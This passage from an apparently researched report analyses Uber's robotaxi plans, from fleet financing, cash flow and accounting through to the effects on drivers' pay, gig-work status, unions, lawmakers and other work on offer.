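Depots also let robotaxis upload their sensor recordings by cable. The developer can use these recordings to investigate mistakes and train its software, but the sensors record far more than a car can cheaply send over a mobile network. Uploading one terabyte would take about 44 hours at 50 megabits a second, but about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-a-second cable.

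Uber Autonomous Solutions, a service Uber sells to its partners, offers vehicle financing, fleet-management tools, help with regulation and remote assistance, according to Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge. A small developer could therefore rely on Uber for most of the business apart from the car and its driving system. Uber is also acquiring property for depots, so it could end up with long-term costs in a city even if it owned none of the cars there.

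### Will robotaxis "financialise"?

Khosrowshahi predicts that robotaxis will "financialise" as data centres have. Technology companies often rent data centres that other investors paid for, largely with borrowed money. He expects lenders and investors to pay for robotaxis too, once they can see how much a car earns.

Uber hasn't published the terms of such a deal, but a typical one might work like this:

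1. Investors set up a separate company to buy 1,000 robotaxis at $75,000 each. They put in $22.5 million, and lenders provide the other $52.5 million.
2. The company hires a fleet partner to run the cars and pays a developer for the software. Uber sends the cars riders and keeps a share of each fare.
3. The rest of the fares pay for electricity, cleaning, insurance and other running costs.
4. The lenders come next. At 9% interest over five years, the company owes them about $13.5 million a year.
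5. The investors keep whatever is left, plus anything the cars fetch at the end.
6. If the fares don't cover the loan, Uber pays the difference, provided it has guaranteed a minimum. Otherwise the lenders can seize the cars and sell them.

The next table uses the running costs from the earlier example of a single car, with a $17 fare and a 20% share for Uber.

| Trips per car per day | Cash after running costs | Loan payment | Left for investors |
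|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $48.1 million | $13.5 million | $34.6 million |
| 15 | $21.1 million | $13.5 million | $7.6 million |
| 10 | $7.5 million | $13.5 million | Shortfall of $6.0 million |

The lenders are safe down to about 12 trips per car a day. The investors are much more exposed, especially to falling fares. At $12 a ride and 25 trips per car a day, the company would have about $15.1 million a year after running costs. Paying the lenders would leave only $1.6 million of that for investors who had put in $22.5 million. Over five years, they would get back little more than a third of their money.

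A guarantee from Uber would make the loan easier to get but would return much of the risk to Uber. If Uber promised to cover the whole loan payment, it would owe $6 million in a year when the cars averaged 10 trips a day. In the worst case, it would pay $67.5 million over five years, or 90% of the cars' cost.

The comparison between robotaxis and data centres is weakest on financing. A data centre's owner can often borrow because a large technology company has signed a long lease. Robotaxi riders pay one trip at a time and can switch to another app whenever they like, so lenders may want a guarantee from Uber in place of a lease. But a robotaxi's owner, unlike a data centre's, can move it to a busier city if the driving system works there and regulators allow it.

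Khosrowshahi also compared Uber to Marriott, which doesn't have to own the hotels that carry its name. But a hotel can last for decades and stands on land that may rise in value. Investors in robotaxis have perhaps five years to recover their money, and will probably want a higher return or more protection.

### What has Uber signed?

Uber has been discussing outside finance for more than a year. Reuters' *Uber in talks with banks, private equity firms to fund robotaxi expansion* (2025) reported that Khosrowshahi said in August 2025 that the company was talking to private equity firms and banks, and that there would be "plenty of financing to go around" once it had proved how much a car could earn each day. In February 2026 he said Uber was "very, very early on that path" but promised news about fleet financing. Six months later, Uber was still "evaluating" structures to bring in outside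 investors.

| Arrangement | Status | Who pays for the cars |
|---|---|---|
| At least 35,000 Lucids | Signed, with conditions | Uber and fleet operators it chooses |
| First 10,000 Rivians | Signed, with conditions | Uber or its fleet partners |
| 25,000 cars with Waabi's software | Promised exclusively to Uber, but Waabi had no final deal with a carmaker in April 2026 | Not announced |
| Outside investors taking over Uber's commitments | Intended | Investors and lenders |

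The contracts therefore require Uber to ensure that someone buys the cars, but don't specify who. If fleet partners can't borrow enough, Uber will have to lend them the money, guarantee their loans or buy more of the cars itself.

Waymo has shown that large lenders are willing to back robotaxis. In October 2026 it took on its first debt, borrowing $5 billion from a group led by Pimco, Blackstone and Sixth Street (Dina, 2026, *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*). Waymo had sought just over $3 billion, so demand was strong. The interest rate was 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark. If the benchmark were 4%, Waymo would pay 9.25%, or about $460 million a year.

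But the lenders were backing all of Waymo, which belongs to Alphabet and had raised $16 billion from shareholders in February. Most of Uber's partners have small fleets and short track records. Lenders to a company that owned 1,000 Lucids in one city would depend on those cars' fares and whatever Uber had promised.

### Can Uber afford the plan?

Uber can afford more than $10 billion over several years. It generated $10.1 billion of free cash flow in the 12 months to June 2026, up from $9.8 billion in 2025. If it spread $10 billion evenly over five years, it would spend about a fifth of that cash flow each year. In August 2025, when annual cash flow was around $7 billion, Uber told investors it would use a "modest" portion of it for robotaxis, Reuters reported.

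Uber needs money for other plans too. It aims to spend about half of its free cash flow on buying back its own shares. It is also acquiring Delivery Hero, a Berlin-based food-delivery company, and expects to complete the deal in the second half of 2027. In the second quarter of 2026, Uber spent about $4 billion on shares and derivatives that gave it an economic interest of roughly 37% in Delivery Hero. At the same price, the other 63% would cost about $6.8 billion, not counting any premium or any debts Delivery Hero has.

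| July 2026 to December 2027 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted cash at the end of June 2026 | 5.4 |
| Free cash flow, at the current rate | +15.2 |
| Share buybacks, at half of free cash flow | −7.6 |
| Rest of Delivery Hero, at the price paid so far | −6.8 |
| Left before borrowing | 6.2 |

Robotaxi spending of $2 billion a year would use $3 billion of the $6.2 billion. Uber needs some cash for daily operations, so it wouldn't have much to spare, but it intends to pay for part of Delivery Hero with debt. It could also sell some of its $12.5 billion of investments, most of which are in listed companies.

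Krishnamurthy said in February that investing in AVs and returning cash to shareholders was "not a trade-off", but large purchases do seem to compete with buybacks. Uber bought back about $3 billion of shares in the first quarter but only $510 million in the second, when it was building its stake in Delivery Hero. On Uber's August call, Krishnamurthy said buybacks would recover in "months, not quarters". The Delivery Hero purchase caused the drop, not robotaxis, and most of the spending on robotaxis is still to come.

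Free cash flow also gives an incomplete picture of what Uber can spend, because it doesn't subtract share buybacks, acquisitions or stakes in companies such as Lucid. Uber had $9.1 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2025, according to eWeek's *Uber’s Stock Drops Despite Strong Q3 Earnings*. Nine months later it had $5.4 billion, although it had generated about $7.9 billion of free cash flow in between.

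The November results show that Uber's main business was still growing. Adjusted EBITDA was $3.0 billion in the third quarter, 31% more than a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer, and Uber forecast $3.13 billion to $3.23 billion for the fourth. Szumski called the profit forecast slightly soft.

The greater danger is that Uber's cash could shrink when the company needs it most. If Waymo and Tesla won many of its riders, Uber would earn less from its existing business and have more reason to buy its own robotaxis. Outside lenders might also hesitate to finance cars for an app that was losing customers.

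### How the spending reaches the accounts

Uber's net income fell from $2.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $512 million in the third, partly because it had a $1.6 billion gain on the value of its stakes in the second quarter and a $476 million loss in the third. Operating income, which excludes those gains and losses, fell much less, from $1.9 billion to $1.4 billion.

Listed shares such as Lucid's have a new price every day. Uber usually revalues its stakes in private developers such as Wayve and Waabi only after another share sale or a clear sign of trouble, so it may report a loss long after the problems begin. Neither the second-quarter gain nor the third-quarter loss measures how well robotaxis are doing, because many of the stakes are in other kinds of business.

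The cost of buying robotaxis would reduce Uber's operating profit gradually. If Uber bought 10,000 for $750 million, its free cash flow would fall by that amount when it paid. The cars would appear on the balance sheet as property, and depreciation would reduce operating profit by $150 million a year for five years. Adjusted EBITDA excludes depreciation, so it would make owning the cars look more profitable than it is.

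Owning the cars would also increase Uber's reported revenue. When Uber takes a 20% commission on a $17 ride in a partner's car, its revenue might be $3.40. If it owns the car and sells the ride itself, it would probably report the whole $17, along with the cost of running the car. Investors could mistake this change in reporting for rapid growth.

A separate company keeps cars and loans off Uber's balance sheet only if Uber doesn't control it. Under American accounting rules, control depends on who makes the important decisions and who bears the losses. If Uber decided where the cars operated and guaranteed most of their income, it might have to include the company's cars and debts in its own accounts.

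### How far has Uber left the asset-light model?

Walter Piecyk of LightShed Partners told the Financial Times that Uber's recent spending was "step one in a complete narrative change". He thinks the company is "easing people into the concept" of owning fleets. Uber describes its support as temporary and selective, a way to get an industry started before investors take over.

So far, Uber has changed its model more in its contracts than on its balance sheet. It held $1.9 billion of property and equipment at the end of 2025. If it spent $7.5 billion on cars over five years, at $1.5 billion a year, and depreciated each car over five years, the fleet would be worth about $3.75 billion on its books at the end. That would triple its property, but yearly capital spending would still be less than 1% of 2025's gross bookings. Uber would own a large fleet but would still be a marketplace, with most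 trips in other people's cars.

Nick Jones of BNP Paribas asked whether Uber could spend heavily now and "pull that back" later, or would become "a more structurally capital-intensive company". He said investors disagreed on whether they wanted Uber to operate fleets at all. Uber could cut its spending fairly easily by ordering no more cars once its minimum purchases end. But the Lucid order alone could run until 2034, and a fleet with a five-year life would need replacing before then. If outside investors weren't financing the cars by the time they needed replacing, Uber would have to pay for a second set or let its service shrink.

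Investors may also buy only the best fleets. They might buy robotaxis in San Francisco, where fares are high and trips are short, and leave Uber with the cars in cities where each averages 12 trips a day. Uber would then look less capital-intensive but own the least profitable part of the business.

Piecyk's view seems closer to the evidence for the next few years, since Uber has said it will buy cars and has promised large orders. Uber's account could still prove right in the longer term. A sale of several thousand robotaxis to investors, without a guarantee of their income, would be good evidence for it. A sale with a full guarantee would transfer ownership but leave much of the risk with Uber.

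### How have investors reacted?

Uber's shares have fallen, but it is hard to tell how much the robotaxi spending contributed. In August 2026 they were down 12% for the year, and The Next Web gave robotaxis as the main reason, ahead of slower trip growth caused by competition in Brazil. The Delivery Hero purchase and smaller buybacks may also have contributed. The 23% six-month fall reported in April overlaps with this period, so the two figures shouldn't be added together. Fuel costs and worries about demand also contributed to that earlier fall.

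Investors also have two opposite reasons to worry. Some fear that Waymo and Tesla will take Uber's customers, which is an argument for spending more. Others bought the shares after Uber became profitable and don't want it to spend heavily again. Piecyk called this a "balancing [act]" and said progress at Waymo and Tesla had hurt the stock. The 4% fall on the day Uber confirmed Waymo's notice supports him, because it followed news about a competitor rather than Uber's spending.

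Szumski considered the shares fairly valued in November but rated the uncertainty of his estimate "Very High". A signed deal with outside investors would address one of his main concerns, that Uber may have to own robotaxis itself.

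## What will happen to Uber's drivers?

Robotaxis probably won't shrink Uber's worldwide workforce for several years, but they could take a lot of work from drivers in a few American cities much sooner. Without dismissing anyone, Uber could recruit fewer drivers, and those who stayed could get fewer or worse trips.

### Who drives for Uber?

Uber reported that a record 10.2 million drivers and couriers earned over $25 billion on its platform in the second quarter of 2026. That averages about $2,450 each, or $190 a week, before fuel and other costs. Uber doesn't separate drivers from couriers, or Americans from everyone else, in its results, so the average combines full-time drivers in California with people who deliver a few meals a week in much poorer countries.

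Most of Uber's drivers work part-time. According to Uber's policy paper *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy* (May 2026), 61% of drivers and couriers use the app for fewer than 20 hours a week and 85% for fewer than 40. The other 15%, about 1.5 million people, do far more than 15% of the work. If those working under 20 hours, 20 to 39 hours, and 40 or more averaged 8, 28 and 50 hours a week respectively, the last group would work about 39% of all the hours.

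Turnover among Uber's drivers is high. *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy* (Cook, Diamond and colleagues, 2021) used Uber's records from 2015 to 2017 and found that more than 60% of new American drivers had stopped within six months. Many drivers also have other jobs. *Driving the Gig Economy* (Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues) found that new ride-hailing drivers were increasingly likely to combine the work with a wage or salaried job. People who had lost jobs found ride-hailing a much more attractive fallback than driving a taxi, so robotaxis could also hurt people who would have started driving for Uber after a layoff.

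### How much work could robotaxis take?

If each made 25 trips a day, 120,000 robotaxis would make about 1.1 billion trips a year, or roughly 7% of Uber's current total, which includes deliveries. Uber's trips grew 18% in the year to the second quarter of 2026 and 16% in the year to the third. At either rate, Uber's annual total would grow by 1.1 billion trips in about five months.

Uber estimates that one robotaxi in California does the work of about four drivers, because most drivers work part-time and the car is online for most of the day. This is plausible if a car makes 25 trips a day, or 175 a week. Four drivers sharing those trips would make about 44 each, which would take around 22 hours at two trips an hour. At the same ratio, 120,000 robotaxis would do the work of 480,000 people, fewer than 5% of Uber's drivers and couriers. That work would amount to fewer than 480,000 full-time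 jobs.

The robotaxis won't be spread evenly, though. AVs make up less than 0.5% of Uber's trips worldwide, but Waymo already had about 16% of San Francisco's ride-hailing market in February 2026. If that was its share of trips, human drivers lost trips unless the market was at least 19% bigger than it would have been without Waymo.

Robotaxis also save their owners the most money in cities where drivers are most expensive, so Uber warns in its policy paper that AV companies may favour cities with strong pay protections. Uber has an interest in making that warning because it has fought many such protections, but the incentive is real. But Uber also serves 8,000 American cities where it thinks AVs probably won't be workable in the foreseeable future. Drivers there may see no robotaxis for years, while those in San Francisco and Los Angeles face several competing fleets.

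### What has happened to drivers' pay so far?

Uber acknowledges in the policy paper that drivers earned less per hour in 2025 and spent less of their time on trips in San Francisco and Los Angeles, where Waymo sells rides through its own app. In Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix, where robotaxis and drivers shared Uber's app, Uber says trips rose and earnings "stayed consistent". It argues that a mixed network therefore protects drivers.

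The comparison is weak evidence for that. Sherwood News reported in late 2025 that Waymo had more than 400 cars in Phoenix but mostly used its own app there. Phoenix therefore looked more like San Francisco than Uber's description suggests. In September 2025 Waymo had just over 100 cars in Austin and only dozens in Atlanta, too few to make much difference to most drivers.

Uber has also been recruiting fewer drivers in cities with robotaxis, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Uber Is Recruiting Fewer Drivers in Cities With Robotaxis*. Khosrowshahi says this protects existing drivers' earnings. He also says drivers in Austin and Atlanta are busier and "making more money" than those in cities without robotaxis, because robotaxis seem to attract more riders. Slower recruitment and extra riders could both be raising drivers' pay, but slower recruitment only shifts the lost income to people who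 would otherwise have started driving.

The Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union disagrees with Khosrowshahi. It says members have had lower pay, longer waits and fewer fares since Waymo arrived in June 2025 (Axios, *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis*, 2026). But *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the union has no hard data, only complaints and screenshots of earnings from a group chat. Drivers who are doing badly are probably more likely to post.

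Gridwise, which collects earnings data from drivers, has compared those three cities, plus San Francisco and Los Angeles, with the whole country. Drivers in the five cities completed 5.3% fewer trips per hour in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, Quartz reported. The national decline was 2.6%, according to Gridwise (2026). For a driver who used to make 40 trips a week, the difference is about one trip a week, or roughly $11 at Mohamed Drissi's average pay in the Portland test.

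Gridwise's newer data are more encouraging for drivers. *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* shows that ride-hailing companies kept a smaller share of fares in all five cities in the second quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2024.

| City | Change in the median platform fee rate |
|---|---|
| Rest of the country | +6.9% |
| Los Angeles | −3.3% |
| Phoenix | −12.9% |
| Austin | −18.4% |
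| Atlanta | −28.7% |
| San Francisco | −46.3% |

San Francisco's rate fell from 19.0% to 10.2%. These rates are far below the take rates that Consumer Reports found, presumably because Gridwise doesn't count insurance and some other charges as part of the platform's fee. Bonuses and other incentives in the five cities rose from a combined 91 cents a trip to $1.61.

Drivers in San Francisco earned 16% more per quarter than two years earlier, although the median rider's price hadn't changed. This and Uber's report of lower hourly earnings in 2025 could both be true. A driver who worked 20% more hours for 3% less per hour would earn about 16% more. Average earnings would also have risen if the lowest earners had quit, even if no driver's pay had increased.

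In Los Angeles, by contrast, drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to Gridwise data reported in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). Gridwise says its comparison can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in these markets. For example, Uber has been using savings on insurance to cut prices in both Californian cities. Gig workers' earnings also fell 2% nationwide in 2025, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Waymo Narrows Price Gap With Uber and Lyft*, so some drivers would probably have earned less even without robotaxis.

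Uber's pay algorithm could also cause drivers' pay to fall. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns and colleagues, University of Oxford, 2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers who had obtained their own data from Uber. Most of these drivers earned less per hour after Uber introduced dynamic pricing in 2023, which varies fares and pay separately from trip to trip. Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%. Uber disputes the findings, and drivers who volunteer their data may not be typical. But these drivers' pay fell when Britain had no commercial robotaxis, so a fall in pay in an American city isn't enough to show that robotaxis caused it.

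The best-designed study so far comes from Wuhan in China, where Baidu runs a large robotaxi service. Yu and colleagues collected more than 200,000 daily records of taxi drivers' incomes and used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in income among drivers exposed to robotaxis with the change among other drivers over the same period. For example, if exposed drivers' incomes fell 13% and the others' fell 2%, the method would attribute 11 percentage points of the fall to robotaxis, assuming that both groups' incomes would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

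The study found that robotaxis cut taxi drivers' daily income by 10.9% in the short run. In a separate survey, drivers said they were working longer hours under more stress, and more of them were looking for other work. Uber's drivers might lose less, because they can more easily move to another part of the city or switch to deliveries. But given this result, robotaxis probably do drivers some harm once a city has a lot of them.

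### Do robotaxis create new trips or take existing ones?

*Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026), by the market research company YipitData, uses emailed receipts from Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area to compare 268 Uber riders who began using Waymo's app in late 2025 with 9,493 who never did. From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, Uber trips fell 13.8% among the Waymo users and 13.2% among the others. Over the same period, the Waymo users' total rides, including Lyft and Waymo, rose from 22.8 to 25.3 per person per half-year.

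That suggests most of the Waymo rides were additional. However, the people who tried Waymo were unusually heavy Uber users, and some may have needed more rides because they had moved house or sold a car. Without Waymo, they might have taken those rides with human drivers. Later customers may also care more about price. Waymo's average Bay Area fare was $19.69 in early 2026, compared with $17.47 on Uber and $15.47 on Lyft, and the gap had been narrowing. If Waymo became the cheapest, it would probably take more trips from drivers.

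Drivers also lose bargaining power if robotaxis weaken Uber's competitors. In *Outside Options and Labor Supply*, Caldwell and Oehlsen (2026) used randomised pay experiments to estimate how much less Uber drivers would work if Uber paid them less. From this they calculated that Uber could hold pay 68% below the value of a driver's work when drivers had no other app, and about 50% below when they had one. If an hour of driving were worth $30 to Uber, that would imply hourly pay of $9.60 without another app and about $15 with one. Waymo competes with Uber for riders but doesn't hire drivers, so if it replaced Lyft in a city, drivers there would have only Uber to work for.

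### How might drivers' work change?

If robotaxis arrive slowly enough, growth in demand could offset the trips they take from drivers. Suppose human drivers make all of a city's 1 million weekly trips and demand grows 10% a year. A fleet of 2,000 robotaxis, each making 175 trips a week, would take 350,000 of the weekly trips. Drivers would still have about 1 million if the fleet took a little over three years to arrive, but 750,000 if it arrived within one year. Andrew Macdonald, Uber's president, said in 2025 that the number of drivers could rise as people gave up their own cars.

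Where growth isn't enough, high turnover would let Uber shrink its workforce without removing anyone from the app. In a city with 10,000 drivers where half leave each year, recruiting 3,000 replacements a year instead of 5,000 would leave 8,000 drivers after one year and 7,000 after two. This seems the most likely course over the next few years, since Uber is already recruiting less in robotaxi cities.

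Something similar happened to taxi drivers when Uber arrived. Abraham and colleagues found that low-earning taxi drivers became more likely to quit, while high earners left at about the same rate as before. In cities that didn't limit the number of taxis, both groups lost income. The losses were smaller or absent in more heavily regulated cities.

Drivers could also end up working mainly at busy times and in places robotaxis don't serve. Uber wants robotaxis to provide a steady supply of cars while drivers handle the peaks, according to Axios' *Uber sees opportunity, not threat, in robotaxis* (2026). For example, a driver who earned $30 an hour for 15 peak hours and $18 an hour for 25 off-peak hours would make $900 a week. If robotaxis took all the off-peak work, the driver's average would rise from $22.50 to $30 an hour, but weekly income would fall to $450. Uber could therefore accurately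 report higher hourly earnings even if full-time drivers were struggling to pay their rent.

It is unclear whether enough drivers would stay on those terms. UCLA Anderson Review's *Uber’s Conundrum* describes a simulation by Francisco Castro, Jian Gao and Sébastien Martin, based on 1.1 million midday trips in New York in January 2020. As the simulated ride-hailing company added AVs and gave them priority, drivers earned less and quit, in some cases faster than the AVs could replace them. To slow the departures, the company had to favour drivers again until it owned enough AVs to do without them.

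In the simulation, 93% of the people who requested a ride got one when the company had 13,000 human-driven cars, compared with 84% when it had 9,000 AVs and no drivers. Service fell by about 5% in Times Square and 13% in Stapleton, on Staten Island. The smaller fleet probably explains part of the decline, and the simulation leaves out the evening peak, when Uber expects to need drivers most. Still, the result shows why Uber can't simply give drivers whatever work is left. It may have to pay them more per trip to keep them available.

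Some passengers also need a driver's help. Uber's policy paper mentions older people and riders with folding wheelchairs, who may need help getting in. Leah Kaplan, a doctoral student who worked on a study of robotaxis and employment, says in GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025) that people watching a self-driving car easily forget what else the driver used to provide. Trips with these passengers will keep some drivers in work, but they take longer, and drivers will gain little from them unless Uber pays for the extra time.

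### When does Uber expect drivers to lose work?

Khosrowshahi has become more open about displacement, though he still puts most of it far in the future. In September 2025 he said Uber would have more human drivers and couriers over the next five to seven years because it was growing so quickly, but that displacement would be a real issue in 10 to 15 years. In February 2026 he said robots of some kind could handle most of Uber's trips, probably within 20 years rather than 10, according to *Uber CEO predicts most rides could be robot operated within 20 years* (Angelo, 2026). Three months later, Uber conceded in its policy paper that AVs could mean "less work for many drivers over the long run".

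Those forecasts are reasonable for Uber as a whole. In Brazil, its busiest market, Uber had too few motorcycle drivers in 2026 and was spending more to attract them. But a worldwide forecast is little help to drivers in San Francisco, where Uber says hourly earnings have already fallen.

Uber's preferred remedy is a long transition in which robotaxis and drivers share its app. In *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits* (2026), the Eno Center for Transportation expects the effects on workers to differ widely between mixed networks and robotaxi-only ones. Sellers (2026), in *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union*, quotes a former Uber executive who told the Financial Times, "For AVs to scale, drivers have to lose," and argues that Uber's new concern for drivers has more to do with Waymo than with the drivers themselves.

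### Why does gig status matter?

Most of Uber's American drivers are independent contractors, so they generally have no right to severance pay or advance notice of a layoff. Standard unemployment insurance seldom covers them either, which is why Congress had to create a temporary programme for contractors and other self-employed people during the pandemic. Even with better coverage, a driver whose trips fell from 60 a week to 40 might find it hard to claim, because the job would have no end date.

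Drivers also have fixed costs. Suppose one takes in $900 a week, pays $150 for a car loan and insurance, and spends $150 on fuel, leaving $600. If trips fell by a third, the driver would take in $600 and spend $100 on fuel but still owe $150 for the loan and insurance. That would leave $350, or 42% less than before.

Drivers' legal status varies by country. Britain's Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber's drivers were "workers", which entitles them to a minimum wage and holiday pay but not to redundancy pay.

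California voters approved Proposition 22 in 2020 after an expensive campaign by Uber and other gig companies. It keeps drivers as contractors but guarantees them 120% of the minimum wage, plus an allowance for mileage. The guarantee covers only "engaged" time, from accepting a trip to completing it. At the 2026 state minimum of $16.90 an hour, a driver with 30 engaged hours a week is guaranteed about $608 before mileage. If robotaxis lengthened the waits between trips and engaged time fell to 24 hours, the guarantee would drop to $487, even if the driver still spent 40 hours in the car. The driver could also lose half of the health-insurance subsidy, because the full amount requires an average of 25 engaged hours a week.

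### What are unions and lawmakers doing?

California passed a law in October 2025 that lets its roughly 800,000 ride-hailing drivers unionise while remaining contractors. As part of the deal, the state also reduced the insurance that Uber and Lyft must carry. Massachusetts voters had approved a similar right in 2024, and in 2026 Illinois lawmakers passed a bill covering more than 100,000 drivers. According to The Rideshare Guy, Uber backed the Illinois bill, while AFSCME Council 31, a public employees' union, opposed it because it might keep drivers from ever getting full employee benefits.

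A union could negotiate with Uber over pay, or over which trips go to robotaxis first. It would have little leverage over Waymo, which has no drivers to organise. A strike would also become less effective as robotaxis multiplied, because riders could still get a car.

Drivers have also turned to regulators and city governments. Newsday (2026) reported that about two dozen drivers and supporters protested at the California Public Utilities Commission in January 2026, though they talked mainly about safety. The Atlanta union wants to bar robotaxis from picking up passengers at the city's airport, where drivers have long found fares reliably.

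It has also asked the city for a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride, to pay for job training and grants for displaced drivers. At 25 trips a day, one car would raise about $4,600 to $9,100 a year. If that car did the work of four drivers, the fund would have roughly $1,100 to $2,300 a year for each of them. That could pay for a short course but wouldn't replace much income.

Other proposals would require a person in the vehicle. Boston city councillors proposed requiring a human safety operator in AVs in 2025. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require one in heavy autonomous trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Such a rule would preserve jobs by removing the main financial reason for robotaxis. It would also prevent the lower fares, and possibly some of the safety benefits, that driverless cars could bring.

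The quota for human drivers that Uber's lobbyists proposed in New Jersey is milder. It would leave 15% of rides to robotaxis and expire after three years. That 15% is close to the share Waymo already has in San Francisco, and drivers could still lose about one trip in seven if the market didn't grow. Waymo says such rules are unnecessary because it already operates alongside human-driven services. Manny Pastreich, president of the service workers' union 32BJ SEIU, told the Financial Times that pressure from Uber and labour had helped delay robotaxis, but he isn't counting on Uber's support to last.

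### What other work can Uber offer?

Uber's newest alternative is digital work for AI companies. On its November 2025 call, Uber described "new digital tasks" from its AI Solutions business as a way to broaden earnings for its drivers and couriers, who then numbered 9.4 million. Drivers can use the tasks to supplement their income, according to PYMNTS's *Uber Looks to AI and Autonomous Vehicles to Drive Next-Gen Growth* (2025). Uber didn't say how many people were doing them or what they earned. Paying 480,000 people $100 a week for such work would cost Uber about $2.5 billion a year. AI may also learn to do many of the simpler tasks.

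Robotaxi fleets also create jobs. Some former Lyft drivers now clean and service Waymo's cars, according to *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026). By a rough calculation, 100 robotaxis would support only about 32 full-time jobs if each car needed an hour of cleaning a day and every 20 cars needed one remote worker for 16 hours a day. Mechanics and depot managers might bring the total to 40. By Uber's ratio, the same cars would do the work of 400 drivers. At 22 hours a week each, those drivers do the equivalent of about 220 full-time jobs.

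Fleet work would therefore replace fewer than one in five of the lost hours. Uber's own paper says the new roles are "unlikely to absorb the majority of affected drivers". The remote jobs could also be in another state or country. Fleet employees might get steadier pay and better benefits than drivers, but they would work fixed shifts, which wouldn't suit someone who fits driving around another job or childcare.

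Uber also needs people to drive the cars that collect data for its AV partners, though their work would help train the vehicles that replace them. The Rideshare Guy reports that Uber planned to put 500 of these cars on the road in 2026, covering 2 million miles a month. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that is about 580 full-time jobs worldwide.

For most people who lose ride-hailing work, food delivery is the easiest alternative, because they already have the app and often a suitable car. Uber's delivery bookings grew 25% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, faster than its ride bookings. But displaced drivers would compete with existing couriers, and Uber is trying to automate deliveries too. Some of its partners make pavement robots and drones, and it can use robotaxis to deliver meals when few people want rides. On the August call, Khosrowshahi said he was increasingly optimistic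 about drones, which he thinks could deliver dinner in 10 to 15 minutes.
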